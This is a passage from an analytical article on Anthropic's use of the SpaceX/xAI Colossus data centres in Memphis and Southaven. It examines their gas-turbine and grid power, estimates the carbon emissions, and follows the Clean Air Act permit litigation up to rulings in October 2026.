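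This is a fair point about Colossus 1, where xAI removed turbines, although 15 permitted ones remained when Anthropic arrived. But it is a weak defence of xAI's overall approach. A lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the turbines, told Scientific American that dozens of temporary turbines had disappeared from Colossus 1 at about the time similar ones began to appear in Mississippi. By July 2026, state regulators had counted 69 turbines in Southaven.

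### Staying at the frontier

Since well before the Memphis deal, Anthropic has argued that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, and that the world will be safer if some of the leading developers take the dangers seriously. A developer has to have the most capable models to study them, and building them takes enormous amounts of computing and money. Much of that money comes from customers who want the best product. On this view, Anthropic needs so much compute because without it the company would lose customers to less careful rivals, and with them some of its influence over how the technology develops.

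Amodei gave part of this argument in November 2025, when he said that AI capable of speeding up scientific discovery would need infrastructure for "continued development at the frontier". In the same announcement, Anthropic attributed its progress partly to its focus on safety and its research on aligning models with human intentions and understanding their inner workings. In a policy paper a few months earlier, Anthropic projected that it would need a 2 GW data centre to develop a single advanced model in 2027, and a 5 GW one in 2028. It also warned that China had added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in a year while the United States had added several dozen, and called for an "all of the above" approach to energy.

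All this came before the SpaceX deal, and Anthropic has not publicly used it to justify the turbines. The argument applies to Memphis only indirectly, because Anthropic said the new capacity would go to Claude's paying subscribers. That capacity could plausibly still help safety research by earning money and by freeing chips elsewhere for training and experiments, but Anthropic hasn't published figures showing how much research the deal made possible.

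McFoxo objects that Anthropic's ideology caused the shortage in the first place. McFoxo calls this ideology TESCREAL, a critics' acronym for a group of futurist beliefs that includes transhumanism and longtermism, and argues that it also leaves the company untroubled by what happens in South Memphis. McFoxo is right that a company that chooses to build ever larger models is partly responsible for its own shortage. But someone who accepts Anthropic's view of the danger will think that choice was justified, so the objection mostly restates the disagreement about AI.

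A more damaging objection is that, even if Anthropic is right that safety depends on careful developers staying ahead of careless ones, its rent goes to SpaceX, which is also trying to build frontier AI. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year from December 2026, roughly half of what SpaceX raised in its June share sale. Axios noted that even at the start, the deal turned an idle asset into income and spared Musk a multibillion-dollar write-down before that sale. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks Musk's company is among the careless developers. Joshi does, and points to the non-consensual abusive images that people have made with Grok.

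Anthropic could answer that it gained more than its rival did, because it got chips that SpaceX wasn't using well. That may have been true of Colossus 1, but it is harder to argue for Colossus 2, where SpaceX has its own use for the chips. In the long run, Anthropic's place at the frontier depends little on Colossus 1, which is about 2% of the 15 GW of compute that the company had contracted for by October, according to Better Data Center Project.

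### The lack of a clean alternative

Some critics of the deal also argue that changing provider achieves little. Climate Insiders found "only degrees of damage" among the alternatives and called Google's promise to run on carbon-free power around the clock by 2030 "real but unproven". Joshi sees "no good option" either. If they are right, a customer who leaves Claude for Gemini or ChatGPT moves the same demand to another company that is also rushing to build very large data centres.

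The large companies' own figures give this some support. *Not greenwashing, but still…*, a review of their 2025 sustainability reports, found that emissions from the electricity Microsoft uses rose from 4.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to nearly 10 million in 2024, while Google's rose from about 5.9 million to 11.3 million. These totals reflect the power plants on the grids where the companies operate. A second method, which credits companies for clean electricity they have contracted to buy, puts Microsoft's 2024 emissions at about 0.26 million tonnes and Google's at about 3.1 million. If the wind and solar farms would have existed without these purchases, the gap between the two methods overstates the difference the purchases make. But a company that pays for new clean power is doing something Anthropic has not publicly committed to do in the United States.

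The trouble with the argument that there are "only degrees of damage" is that those degrees can differ greatly. Better Data Center Project estimates that electricity for Anthropic's contracted American sites will produce about 35% more carbon dioxide per unit than the national grid average. OraCore, citing figures that Cleanview gave to the news site Heatmap, reports that Anthropic's data centres are more carbon-intensive than those of any of its peers except xAI. Rankings can also change quickly. Lori Lodes, the president of the campaign group Climate Power, said in November that Anthropic had been one of the cleaner companies when the group began tracking air pollution from data centres, and that it now pollutes more than Musk's operation.

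One customer switching providers would make little difference to any of these totals, and could be counterproductive if the new provider's next data centre were dirtier. That is a reasonable excuse for a subscriber, but a much weaker one for Anthropic, which chooses the data centres and can attach conditions to contracts worth billions of dollars. Andy Masley objected to this particular site, and pointing out that other AI companies also pollute doesn't answer that objection.

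## Where the electricity comes from and how much carbon dioxide it adds

Colossus 1 now gets most of its electricity from the public grid, while Colossus 2 has run entirely on gas turbines. Anthropic has chips at both sites, so whether Claude runs on gas depends on how many chips it has at each, and on how one counts the emissions of a grid that mixes gas and coal with nuclear and hydroelectric power.

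### Colossus 1: from turbines to the grid

In 2024 the local grid couldn't power Colossus 1 as soon as xAI wanted to open it, so the company brought in mobile gas generators. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the sites based partly on satellite images, dates the first deliveries to June and the first working group of chips to September. By the following spring the site had 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, Bisnow reported, using aerial photographs published by the Southern Environmental Law Center. Some local leaders said only 15 were running, but the law center replied with thermal images that it said showed all of them in use.

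That description became less accurate once the first substation was delivering 150 MW from the grid. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) dates this to 1 May 2025. The grid power comes from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), which buys it from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company.

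xAI had asked MLGW for another 150 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) follows the construction of the next substation in satellite images. It looked complete in September 2025 but had no visible connection to the building, and by February 2026 cables ran between the two. Cleanview also thinks the substation is finished, and puts the site's total grid supply at 300 MW.

The site's permit covers 15 turbines, and Climate Insiders and others say 15 are still there. But Cleanview could see only 12 in an image taken on 13 May 2026, a week after Anthropic announced its deal. At about 16.5 MW each, those 12 could produce 198 MW.

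SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have published how often these turbines run, but the site's demand gives a rough idea. Epoch AI estimates that the servers can draw 340 MW. Assuming cooling and other equipment add 20%, the whole site needs about 410 MW at full load. The grid can supply 300 MW, which leaves 110 MW, or a little over a quarter, for the turbines. If the servers average 250 MW or less, the grid could meet the site's full demand, and the turbines could serve only as backup. The turbines therefore probably supply between none and about a quarter of the site's electricity.

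TVA says 60% of the electricity it delivers is carbon-free (Fortune, 2025). The rest comes from coal and gas. On that basis, fossil fuels supply between 40% and 56% of Colossus 1's electricity, depending on how much the turbines run.

Joshi overlooks this change. He treats all of the site's electricity consumption, which he puts at 2.9 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, as gas-fired. He discusses a grid connection as something the site could have had, although it had been connected for a year when he wrote. His calculation for the solar plant next door therefore gives its share of all the site's electricity, not just the gas-fired part. Cleanview describes a larger solar project, with a capacity of 100 MW rather than Joshi's 30 MW. At the output per megawatt that Joshi assumes, it would supply about 6% of the site's electricity, so he is still right that the panels are a small remedy.

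### Colossus 2: the Southaven turbines

Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026, according to Cleanview. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* likewise reports that only Colossus 1 has a firm grid supply. A year earlier, MLGW had been studying options for supplying Colossus 2 with between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, but xAI hadn't submitted a final request. When the NAACP asked a court to stop the Southaven turbines, xAI responded that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

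The turbines stand on the site of an old Duke Energy power plant, and power lines carry their electricity across the state border. Published counts of the turbines range from 18 to 69, mainly because xAI kept adding more.

| Date | Turbines | Capacity | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | – | Cleanview |
| January 2026 | 27 | 495 MW | xAI |
| April 2026 | 33 | – | Groups suing xAI |
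| May 2026 | 46 | About 1,000 MW | State regulator |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | About 1,300 MW | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| June 2026 | 60 | – | State regulator |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | State regulator |

The regulator's counts come from *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, by Gaffney, and most of the figures are consistent. Cleanview records 19 new turbines between March and May, with about 500 MW of capacity. These and the 27 that xAI acknowledged in January make 46. Joshi was alarmed by the same 500 MW.

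Only the counts of 46 and 59 turbines truly conflict, because both date from May. The count of 59 is probably right for mid-May. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported that emails from regulators also showed 59 turbines installed, so the official count of 46 was most likely a few weeks old. By the time Stanciuc's article appeared on 14 July, 59 was out of date too.

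Installed turbines aren't necessarily running. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the servers there could draw 490 MW in April and 946 MW by mid-June. With the same 20% added for cooling and other equipment, the June figure comes to about 1,140 MW, or roughly two-thirds of the 1,775 MW of turbine capacity that the regulator counted a month later. A site with no grid connection needs spare turbines in case some fail, and xAI was also preparing for more chips. Multiplying 1,775 MW by the hours in a year would therefore overstate how much gas the plant burns.

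In July SpaceXAI agreed with the Mississippi regulator to remove all the temporary turbines, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. According to Gaffney, the 42 turbines that arrived in 2026 can stay into 2027, the newest of them through July. The other 27 should presumably be gone by the end of 2026, which would leave about 1,280 MW.

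The replacements will also burn gas. In March the state approved 41 permanent turbines with about 1.2 GW of capacity, and its permit board upheld that decision in November, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). Cleanview found none of them in place in May. Some may have arrived since then. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* describes the same number of machines as there are ProEnergy turbines in the permit.

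Even the full 1.2 GW won't be enough for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects its servers to need about 1.5 GW early in 2027, not counting cooling. SpaceX has ordered five much larger turbines, totalling 1.9 GW, from the Korean manufacturer Doosan. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk announced further buildings there in late October. Unless SpaceX obtains a very large grid connection, Colossus 2 will probably still depend on gas after the trailer-mounted turbines are gone.

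### How Anthropic's chips divide between the sites

In June, 95,000 to 105,000 of Anthropic's 325,000 chips were at Colossus 2. SpaceX's own figures allow a better estimate of the power those chips used than robonomics' total does. SpaceX's prospectus, which Epoch AI cites, describes a first group of about 110,000 GB200 processors at Colossus 2 that use about 210 MW. Epoch AI raises this to 239 MW, or about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, to include other computing equipment. At that rate, Anthropic's chips there would need 206 to 228 MW, compared with 340 MW at Colossus 1, so Colossus 2 probably supplied about 40% of Anthropic's power in June.

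Those chips may well have made up most of that first group, since Anthropic was adding GB200s and SpaceX equipped the next two groups with the newer GB300s.

The balance has since shifted towards Colossus 2, but it is hard to say how far because the filings that Cape Fear Advisors compare don't divide the capacity by site. Even 220,000 more chips, the low estimate, would need about 480 MW. If they are all at Colossus 2, Anthropic will be using around 700 MW there, twice what it uses at Colossus 1. Together with Google's chips, that would use all the capacity Epoch AI thought the site had in June and leave none for Grok. Either Colossus 2 has grown considerably since then or some of Anthropic's new chips are elsewhere.

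"Fossil-fuelled" is therefore fully accurate for Colossus 2 and about half true of Colossus 1, judging by the grid's average mix. The critics' description has become more accurate as the contract has grown. In May, Anthropic had just rented the notorious Colossus 1, and few people knew it would also use the newer Colossus 2, which the description already fitted better.

### Why the type of turbine matters

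A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot, expanding gases to spin a shaft that drives a generator. In a simple-cycle turbine, the exhaust leaves through the stack at several hundred degrees, carrying away most of the fuel's energy as heat. A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine, so the plant produces about one and a half times as much electricity from the same fuel.

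Burning natural gas releases about 0.18 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh) of heat in any generator, so emissions per unit of electricity depend almost entirely on efficiency. A simple-cycle turbine that turns a third of the heat into electricity emits about 0.54 tonnes per MWh of electricity, while a combined-cycle plant that converts half emits about 0.36 tonnes. These figures exclude methane leaks from wells and pipelines, which add to the climate impact of both.

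The trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven are simple-cycle machines. They can be installed quickly because they arrive nearly complete and don't need a boiler, steam turbine and cooling system built around them. The Better Data Center Project estimates that simple-cycle turbines and engines make up 80% of the on-site gas capacity planned for Anthropic's data centres. TVA's Allen combined-cycle plant, which is more efficient, is in the same Memphis industrial district as Colossus 1.

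The permanent Southaven turbines probably won't reduce carbon dioxide emissions much, because pollution controls can remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust but not carbon dioxide. The Doosan turbines could make a bigger difference, because power companies often use turbines of that class in combined-cycle plants. If SpaceX adds the steam equipment needed for this, they should emit about a third less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than simple-cycle turbines.

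### Average and marginal emissions

The carbon dioxide from Colossus 2's turbines is simple to attribute, because they burn gas only for the data centre. Emissions from grid power are harder to attribute, because electricity from many plants mixes on the same wires and nobody can trace which plant supplied which building.

One method divides the grid's total emissions by the total electricity it produces and applies that average rate to every customer. Under this method, TVA's 60% carbon-free share is also Colossus 1's share. The other method counts a new customer's marginal emissions, which are the extra emissions from power plants that run harder because that customer has connected. TVA's nuclear reactors already run close to their maximum and its dams have limited water, so when Colossus 1 draws another 100 MW, the extra electricity comes mostly from a gas or coal plant.

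Marginal accounting suits a dispute about whether Anthropic should have signed a contract, because it is better for judging what a decision changed. Average accounting is better for dividing up the emissions of an existing grid, because everybody's shares add up to the true total. By marginal accounting, Colossus 1 is close to fully fossil-fuelled, and Joshi's remark that a grid connection wouldn't have helped the climate "by a massive margin" is fair.

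But marginal figures are much less certain. The plant that supplies the extra power can differ from hour to hour, and a coal plant emits more than twice as much per MWh as an efficient gas plant. Over several years the utility can also build new plants to meet the demand, and these may be cleaner or dirtier than its existing ones.

A data centre that drew 300 MW all year would use about 2.63 million MWh of electricity (300 MW × 8,760 hours).

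| Where the electricity comes from | Pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh | Tonnes per year for 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| US grid, average | 767 | 0.9 million |
| Combined-cycle gas plant, 50% efficient | About 800 | 0.9 million |
| On-site turbines, rate implied by Joshi | About 1,010 | 1.2 million |
| Anthropic's US sites, as estimated by Better Data Center Project | 1,033–1,076 | 1.2–1.3 million |
| Simple-cycle turbines, one-third efficient | About 1,200 | 1.4 million |

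Joshi doesn't state an emissions rate for on-site turbines, but his figures imply 0.46 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. He writes that an additional 500 MW will add about 2 million tonnes a year, and 500 MW running constantly produces 4.38 million MWh a year. The implied rate is a little low, since it would require the turbines to turn about 40% of the gas's heat into electricity.

The top and bottom rows differ by about half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is a lot, but using 300 MW of average American electricity would itself emit 0.9 million tonnes a year. The figures therefore support Joshi's view that the main problem, at least for the climate, is the size of these projects.

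At the same rates, Anthropic's share of the Memphis sites would cause roughly 2.3 million to 3.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the June level if all its chips ran constantly at full power. With 220,000 more chips at Colossus 2, the total would be between 4.6 million and 5.8 million tonnes. These rough totals are closer to upper limits than to best estimates, because no data centre runs at full power all the time.

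They also differ somewhat from the amount the deal added. Colossus 1 had idle capacity before Anthropic arrived, so much of its current consumption is probably new. At Colossus 2, Google and SpaceX also want chips, so the turbines would have burned much of the same gas without Anthropic. Calculating the added amount also means subtracting the emissions from any other data centre Anthropic would have used instead.

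### Joshi's estimates

Joshi estimates that the additional turbines would raise Colossus 2's annual emissions by 65%, from 3.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to about 5.1 million. He adds up the turbines and assumes that they run all the time. At the emissions rate his figures imply, 3.1 million tonnes would require about 770 MW of constant generation, well above the 495 MW that xAI had in January, so his starting point must have included turbines that xAI had planned but not yet installed.

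The data centre's power consumption gives a better estimate of its emissions. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of server power and the 20% allowance for other equipment, Colossus 2 needed about 590 MW in April. At full load, that would produce 2.4 million to 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about half of Joshi's new total. The same calculation for mid-June gives 4.5 million to 5.4 million tonnes. Joshi's figure was too high for the site shortly before he published, but it proved a very good forecast within about a month.

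His more striking claim is that the whole Colossus fleet, existing and planned, will "likely undo" all the emissions that Tesla's electric cars have saved. He calls this his own estimate and doesn't show the calculation, but other numbers in the essay can be used to test it. He says the solar plant's output, about 0.05 terawatt-hours a year, would be about 0.3% of what the data centres will use once the later stages are running. This means the planned fleet would use about 17 terawatt-hours (17 million MWh) a year. If turbines supplied all of it, they would emit 8 million to 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the newly discovered 500 MW might bring the total to about 11 million.

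Tesla had sold close to nine million cars by the end of 2025, so 11 million tonnes would cancel their savings if each car saved about 1.2 tonnes a year. A typical American petrol car emits more than four tonnes a year, and an electric one charged from an average American grid causes perhaps a quarter to a half of that. Savings are smaller where people drive less or burn more coal, but two tonnes per car is a cautious guess for the worldwide average. If that is right, the cars save about 18 million tonnes a year, and Joshi's claim was too strong for the fleet that xAI had planned in May.

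Emissions could still reach 18 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which would take about 4 GW of gas turbines running constantly. In November industry analysts counted 3.6 GW of SpaceX data centres under construction, on top of its existing ones, though nobody knows how much of that will run on gas.

### The estimate for all of Anthropic's sites

The Better Data Center Project estimates Anthropic's emissions across all its suppliers, not just SpaceX. It counts only the 5.9 to 9.6 GW that it can assign to particular sites, out of the 15 GW Anthropic has under contract. For each site, it identifies the on-site generators and the grid plants most likely to respond to the new demand. It concludes that gas will supply about 87% of Anthropic's power in 2028 and coal 11%, and that the sites will emit between 17 million and 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent that year, with a middle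 estimate of 32 million.

The range is wide mainly because nobody outside these companies knows how hard the data centres will run or how much power the cooling will need. At the group's emission rates, 17 million tonnes corresponds to an average draw of about 4 GW and 38 million to about 9 GW. For the middle estimate to be right, the data centres would have to draw about 7.6 GW around the clock, which is 80% of the highest capacity figure. This is possible because Anthropic is so short of computing capacity, but the builders would also have to finish nearly everything on time.

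The group also apply marginal accounting to power from the grid. They credit Anthropic with no renewable power because it has made no direct commitment to new renewable projects in the United States, and existing wind and solar farms won't produce more to meet its demand. This is defensible in a forecast of what Anthropic's growth will cause in the next few years. It would be too harsh if utilities built a lot of wind and solar power to serve these data centres, though the group point to about 200 GW of new fossil-fuelled plants on their way to the grid.

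However, this choice spoils one of their comparisons. They say that Anthropic's emissions could exceed the combined 2025 total for electricity at Google, Microsoft and Meta, which is 32.9 million tonnes, but those companies' figures use average grid rates and Anthropic's use marginal ones. Applying the US average to Anthropic's grid power, with the on-site gas unchanged, would lower the middle estimate from 32 million tonnes to roughly 26 million. Even without that correction, the middle estimate is slightly below 32.9 million, so the claim holds only for the upper part of the range. The statement that Anthropic's electricity is 35% more carbon-intensive than the national average probably has the same weakness, since marginal rates for new demand are nearly always higher than average rates.

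Even so, 26 million tonnes would be a lot for one AI company's electricity, and the estimate leaves out at least 5 GW of contracted capacity that the group couldn't match to a site. Memphis may account for little or none of the 2028 total if Anthropic gives up the SpaceX contract in 2027, as its executives have reportedly suggested. SpaceX would then probably run the same chips on the same gas for itself or another customer.

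## Whether the turbines needed permits

xAI's defence for running turbines without air permits is that they were portable and temporary. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected the main part of that defence for the Southaven plant. No court has ruled on the turbines at Colossus 1, and none has yet found that xAI broke the law at either site.

### What the Clean Air Act requires

Under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of each common pollutant the outdoor air may contain. Each state then writes a plan for staying within those limits. Once the EPA approves a state's plan, federal law requires companies to follow the rules in it.

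Most of the permit rules concern stationary sources, such as power plants and factories. In Mississippi, anyone building a new stationary source of any size must get a construction permit before starting. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) in the Southaven case notes that the state's rules list fifteen exemptions, including recreational heaters and equipment for preparing food for sale. The list also exempts mobile sources, but it has no exemption for temporary sources.

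A gas plant like the one in Southaven needs a stricter permit if it is a "major" source, meaning it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. This counts the most the plant could release, so a plant can be major even if it seldom runs at full power. Before building a major source, a company must show through computer modelling that the plant won't push the area's air over the national limits, and the public must have a chance to comment. The permit then sets emission limits based on the "best available control technology", which regulators decide case by case, weighing the pollution a control would remove against its cost and the energy it uses.

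Separate rules cover especially toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde. A plant that could emit 10 tons a year of any one of them must meet a further limit, test its exhaust and keep monitoring it.

All of this applies to the turbines if they are stationary, but not if they are mobile. The difference is large in practice. By the NAACP's figures, the first 27 turbines in Southaven could release about ten times as much nitrogen oxide per megawatt as the permanent plant the state later approved for the same site. xAI had fitted the 14 smallest with selective catalytic reduction, which uses a chemical reaction to remove most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust, but the other 13 had only a weaker control that injects water. Because xAI had no permit, it was using even the better controls voluntarily.

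### The exemption for portable engines

Site permits make little sense for machines that move around, so the government regulates trucks, trains and construction equipment mainly through standards for their engines. Federal rules treat some portable equipment the same way, such as a generator that a builder tows from job to job, and class it as a "nonroad engine". A portable engine loses this status if it stays in one place for more than 12 months, which is probably where the one-year limit that keeps coming up in this dispute comes from.

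But the definition of a nonroad engine also excludes any engine subject to the EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover stationary combustion turbines that take in at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel energy an hour, or about 3 MW of heat. The EPA calls a turbine stationary if it isn't meant to move while it is working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". A turbine generating power on a parked trailer is therefore stationary. Even the smallest turbines at Colossus 1 took in about six times the threshold, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned online guide to the permits and court papers.

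This is hard for xAI to rebut. Its better argument is that the regulators responsible for both sites accepted the exemption in writing. The same guide reports that the EPA's southeastern office had long advised that turbines at a site for less than 364 days fell outside the Act's operating permit programme. That gave the regulators some reason to think short stays were different. However, the advice did not cover the permission that xAI's opponents say it needed before building anything.

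### Memphis: a year without permits

In August 2024, two months after the first turbines reached Colossus 1, the Southern Environmental Law Center and local groups asked the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, to enforce the law. They wrote again in April 2025, when the site still had no permit.

On 17 June 2025 the NAACP formally warned xAI that it intended to sue. The Clean Air Act requires 60 days' notice for most lawsuits by private citizens, which gives the company time to comply and the authorities time to act. The county issued a permit on 2 July.

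The permit covers 15 turbines and caps their nitrogen oxides at 87 tons a year. Because that is well under the 250-ton threshold for a major source, the county treated the plant as a minor one. The county didn't require the modelling, the best available controls or continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides. *xAI Colossus Memphis* reports that the county's draft permit for comparable turbines at the nearby Allen power plant did include strict controls and continuous monitoring. xAI said the equipment would make its plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country".

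The lighter procedure doesn't seem to have produced a much looser limit. Per megawatt, the cap is close to the one Mississippi later set for the permanent Southaven plant, which went through the full process for a major source. The lack of monitoring matters more, because outsiders can't easily check whether xAI is keeping to the cap.

On the day it issued the permit, the health department explained in a letter to the law center why it had let xAI run turbines without one. It said temporary turbines of any size were nonroad engines and didn't need local permits. The NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, a Memphis environmental group, appealed to the county's air pollution board two weeks later.

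The groups argued that the letter left out the part of the federal definition that excludes engines covered by the EPA's turbine standards. They also said the county should have treated Colossus 1 as a major source. On the day of the permit, xAI was already running at least 22 turbines, and the permit didn't cover 11 of them. The groups estimated that those 11 alone had the potential to emit more than twice the 250-ton threshold.

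The board never decided either point. In December 2025, after a seven-hour hearing, it voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to settle. It accepted xAI's statement that the company had removed the unpermitted turbines.

A month later, on 15 January 2026, the EPA updated its turbine standards and wrote that turbines could be "mounted on a vehicle (or trailer) for portability and still be considered stationary", according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the large law firm Greenberg Traurig. This contradicted the county's reasoning, but it wasn't a new position. The older standards already accounted for turbines on vehicles, and the EPA had said in a December 2024 proposal that those standards generally covered portable turbines. The agency doesn't appear to have taken enforcement action against xAI.

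Some of the turbines may have failed even the 12-month test. The guide's counts from satellite images show 14 turbines of one small model at Colossus 1 on 12 June 2024 and four on 1 July 2025. If the four were among the original 14, they had stayed for more than a year.

xAI therefore probably did need permits in Memphis, though nobody with the power to decide the question has done so. The NAACP's federal lawsuit describes what happened at Colossus 1 but makes no claim over it. By the time Anthropic rented the building, the turbines still running there had a permit.

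### Southaven: the state's two-paragraph letter

xAI used the same approach in Mississippi. According to the NAACP, Brent Mayo, the company's vice president of operations, told a meeting that xAI would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1.

On 25 July 2025, nine days after the Memphis appeal, Mayo emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about xAI's plans for turbines in Southaven. The department replied on 29 July in a two-paragraph letter, saying the turbines were exempt because they were "mobile" (each would stay on a trailer) and "temporary" (each would remain for less than 12 months). The first three turbines were on site by 1 August.

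The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the turbines aren't mobile and that it doesn't matter whether they are temporary. Mississippi's list of exemptions doesn't include temporary sources, and the NAACP says the department had no authority to add one. This is a strong point, because a state can't change a plan the EPA has approved just by writing a letter.

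The NAACP also points to concrete pads, gas lines, transformers and exhaust stacks about three storeys high as signs that xAI was building for the long term. These make "mobile" an odd description of the turbines, but it probably matters more legally that the turbines stay still while they run.

xAI applied in August 2025 to build the permanent plant, and the state granted the permit in March 2026. It covers different machines from the ones on trailers, so it didn't make those legal. Nor could it have excused the earlier construction, because under Mississippi's rules a company that gets a permit late is still liable for having built without one.

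The department's letter had exempted turbines that would be there for less than a year, but the state has since loosened that condition. The permanent turbines were late, so the department let xAI keep some of the temporary ones for another five months, as Lin (2026) reported in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. Those turbines will be there for more than a year, but the department maintains that they comply with state regulations.

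### The lawsuit and the national security argument

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch filed a citizen suit on 14 April 2026. The Clean Air Act allows private citizens to bring such a suit against a polluter when the government hasn't. The NAACP wants the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the turbines until they have permits, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

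On 6 May it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines before a trial. To get one, it has to show that it is likely to win, that its members would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that an order would be fair and in the public interest. The court scheduled a hearing for 24 August.

On 15 June the US Department of Justice asked to join the case and have it dismissed. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), it said that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off power to Grok.

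The department relied on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. Stanley said that Grok was one of only four leading proprietary models able to support national security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on classified networks. He said it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. He warned that limits on xAI's energy or spare computing capacity would severely affect many of the military's tools. Governor Reeves said in a letter that a shutdown would seriously disrupt Mississippi's economy.

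A judge deciding on an injunction could properly weigh these reasons to worry about a sudden shutdown, but they don't affect whether the turbines needed permits. The department's account of the facts also gave no figure for how much of Colossus 2 the military's version of Grok uses.

Anthropic's contract makes the national security argument harder to assess. An estimated 40% of the chips at Colossus 2 are rented to Anthropic and Google, so SpaceX could probably keep the military's Grok running on fewer turbines. But SpaceX has also given up Colossus 1, the site with a large grid connection, so the deal probably left Grok more dependent on the turbines in Southaven.

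The Justice Department said the court didn't need to judge any of this. It argued that the Act lets the government join any citizen suit, and that the right to join includes the right to end the suit. It also said the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law, so a private group can't seek fines payable to the US Treasury when the government objects.

*A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, a note from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, reports that the government had never before joined a citizen suit against a private company to argue that the court must dismiss it. No court had accepted the theory behind the request. Under the Act, the government can already block most citizen suits by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently. The Justice Department objected that relying on that route would force the president to prosecute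 someone he had decided to leave alone. That is a serious constitutional argument, but accepting it would let any administration protect a company from citizen suits just by saying it opposed them.

Greenberg Traurig also noted that officials who choose not to enforce a law normally accept that it applies and has been broken, but here the regulators had never required xAI to get permits. If the EPA's view of the turbines was informal, a court could decide that it wasn't enough to stop the lawsuit, but if it was a definite ruling, opponents might be able to challenge it in court.

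The EPA's January statement made the government's position more awkward. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* that in July the Justice Department said the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also backed its motion. Zeldin was supporting a company whose defence depended on calling its turbines mobile, six months after his agency had written that turbines on trailers could be stationary. Greenberg Traurig cautions that the parties may dispute whether the January statement, made in a rule about emission standards, also settles who needs a construction permit.

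### The October rulings

The August hearing on the injunction didn't take place. According to a report carried by the investment platform Webull, the court postponed it.

By October the Justice Department had asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, to pause the case. xAI supported the request in a brief on 12 October, telling the court that the US military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in a continuing conflict, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The Fifth Circuit refused because the district judge, Debra Brown, hadn't yet ruled on the Justice Department's motion.

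Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but not end it. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the NAACP, quotes her conclusion that "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act would give the government that power. She reasoned that Congress created citizen suits partly for cases where federal and state officials choose not to act.

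In another attempt to end the lawsuit, the Justice Department filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can do so. Moltzen (2026) reported the filing on 24 October in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

xAI had also asked Brown to dismiss the case, and she refused on 30 October. The company had argued that the NAACP had no right to sue, that citizen suits were unconstitutional and that its turbines were exempt. Brown rejected each argument. On the constitutional point, she wrote that people who bring citizen suits are acting for themselves over harm they have suffered, so they aren't using the president's power. On the exemption, she held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

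xAI had also said that it relied on the state's letter. Brown found that the department had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but said that the court wasn't bound by it, as Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The letter could still help xAI later. Courts consider a company's good faith when they set penalties under the Act, and xAI did at least ask the regulator before it installed anything.

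The ruling on mobile sources is the most important so far in the turbine dispute. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the other side's facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP therefore still has to prove its facts, including that the turbines could emit enough to count as a major source. But whether a turbine on a parked trailer is mobile is mostly a question of law, so xAI has lost its main defence unless a higher court disagrees. The facts shouldn't be very hard to prove, since xAI's own consultants had told the state which turbines were arriving and what controls they had.

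### Where the case stands in December 2026

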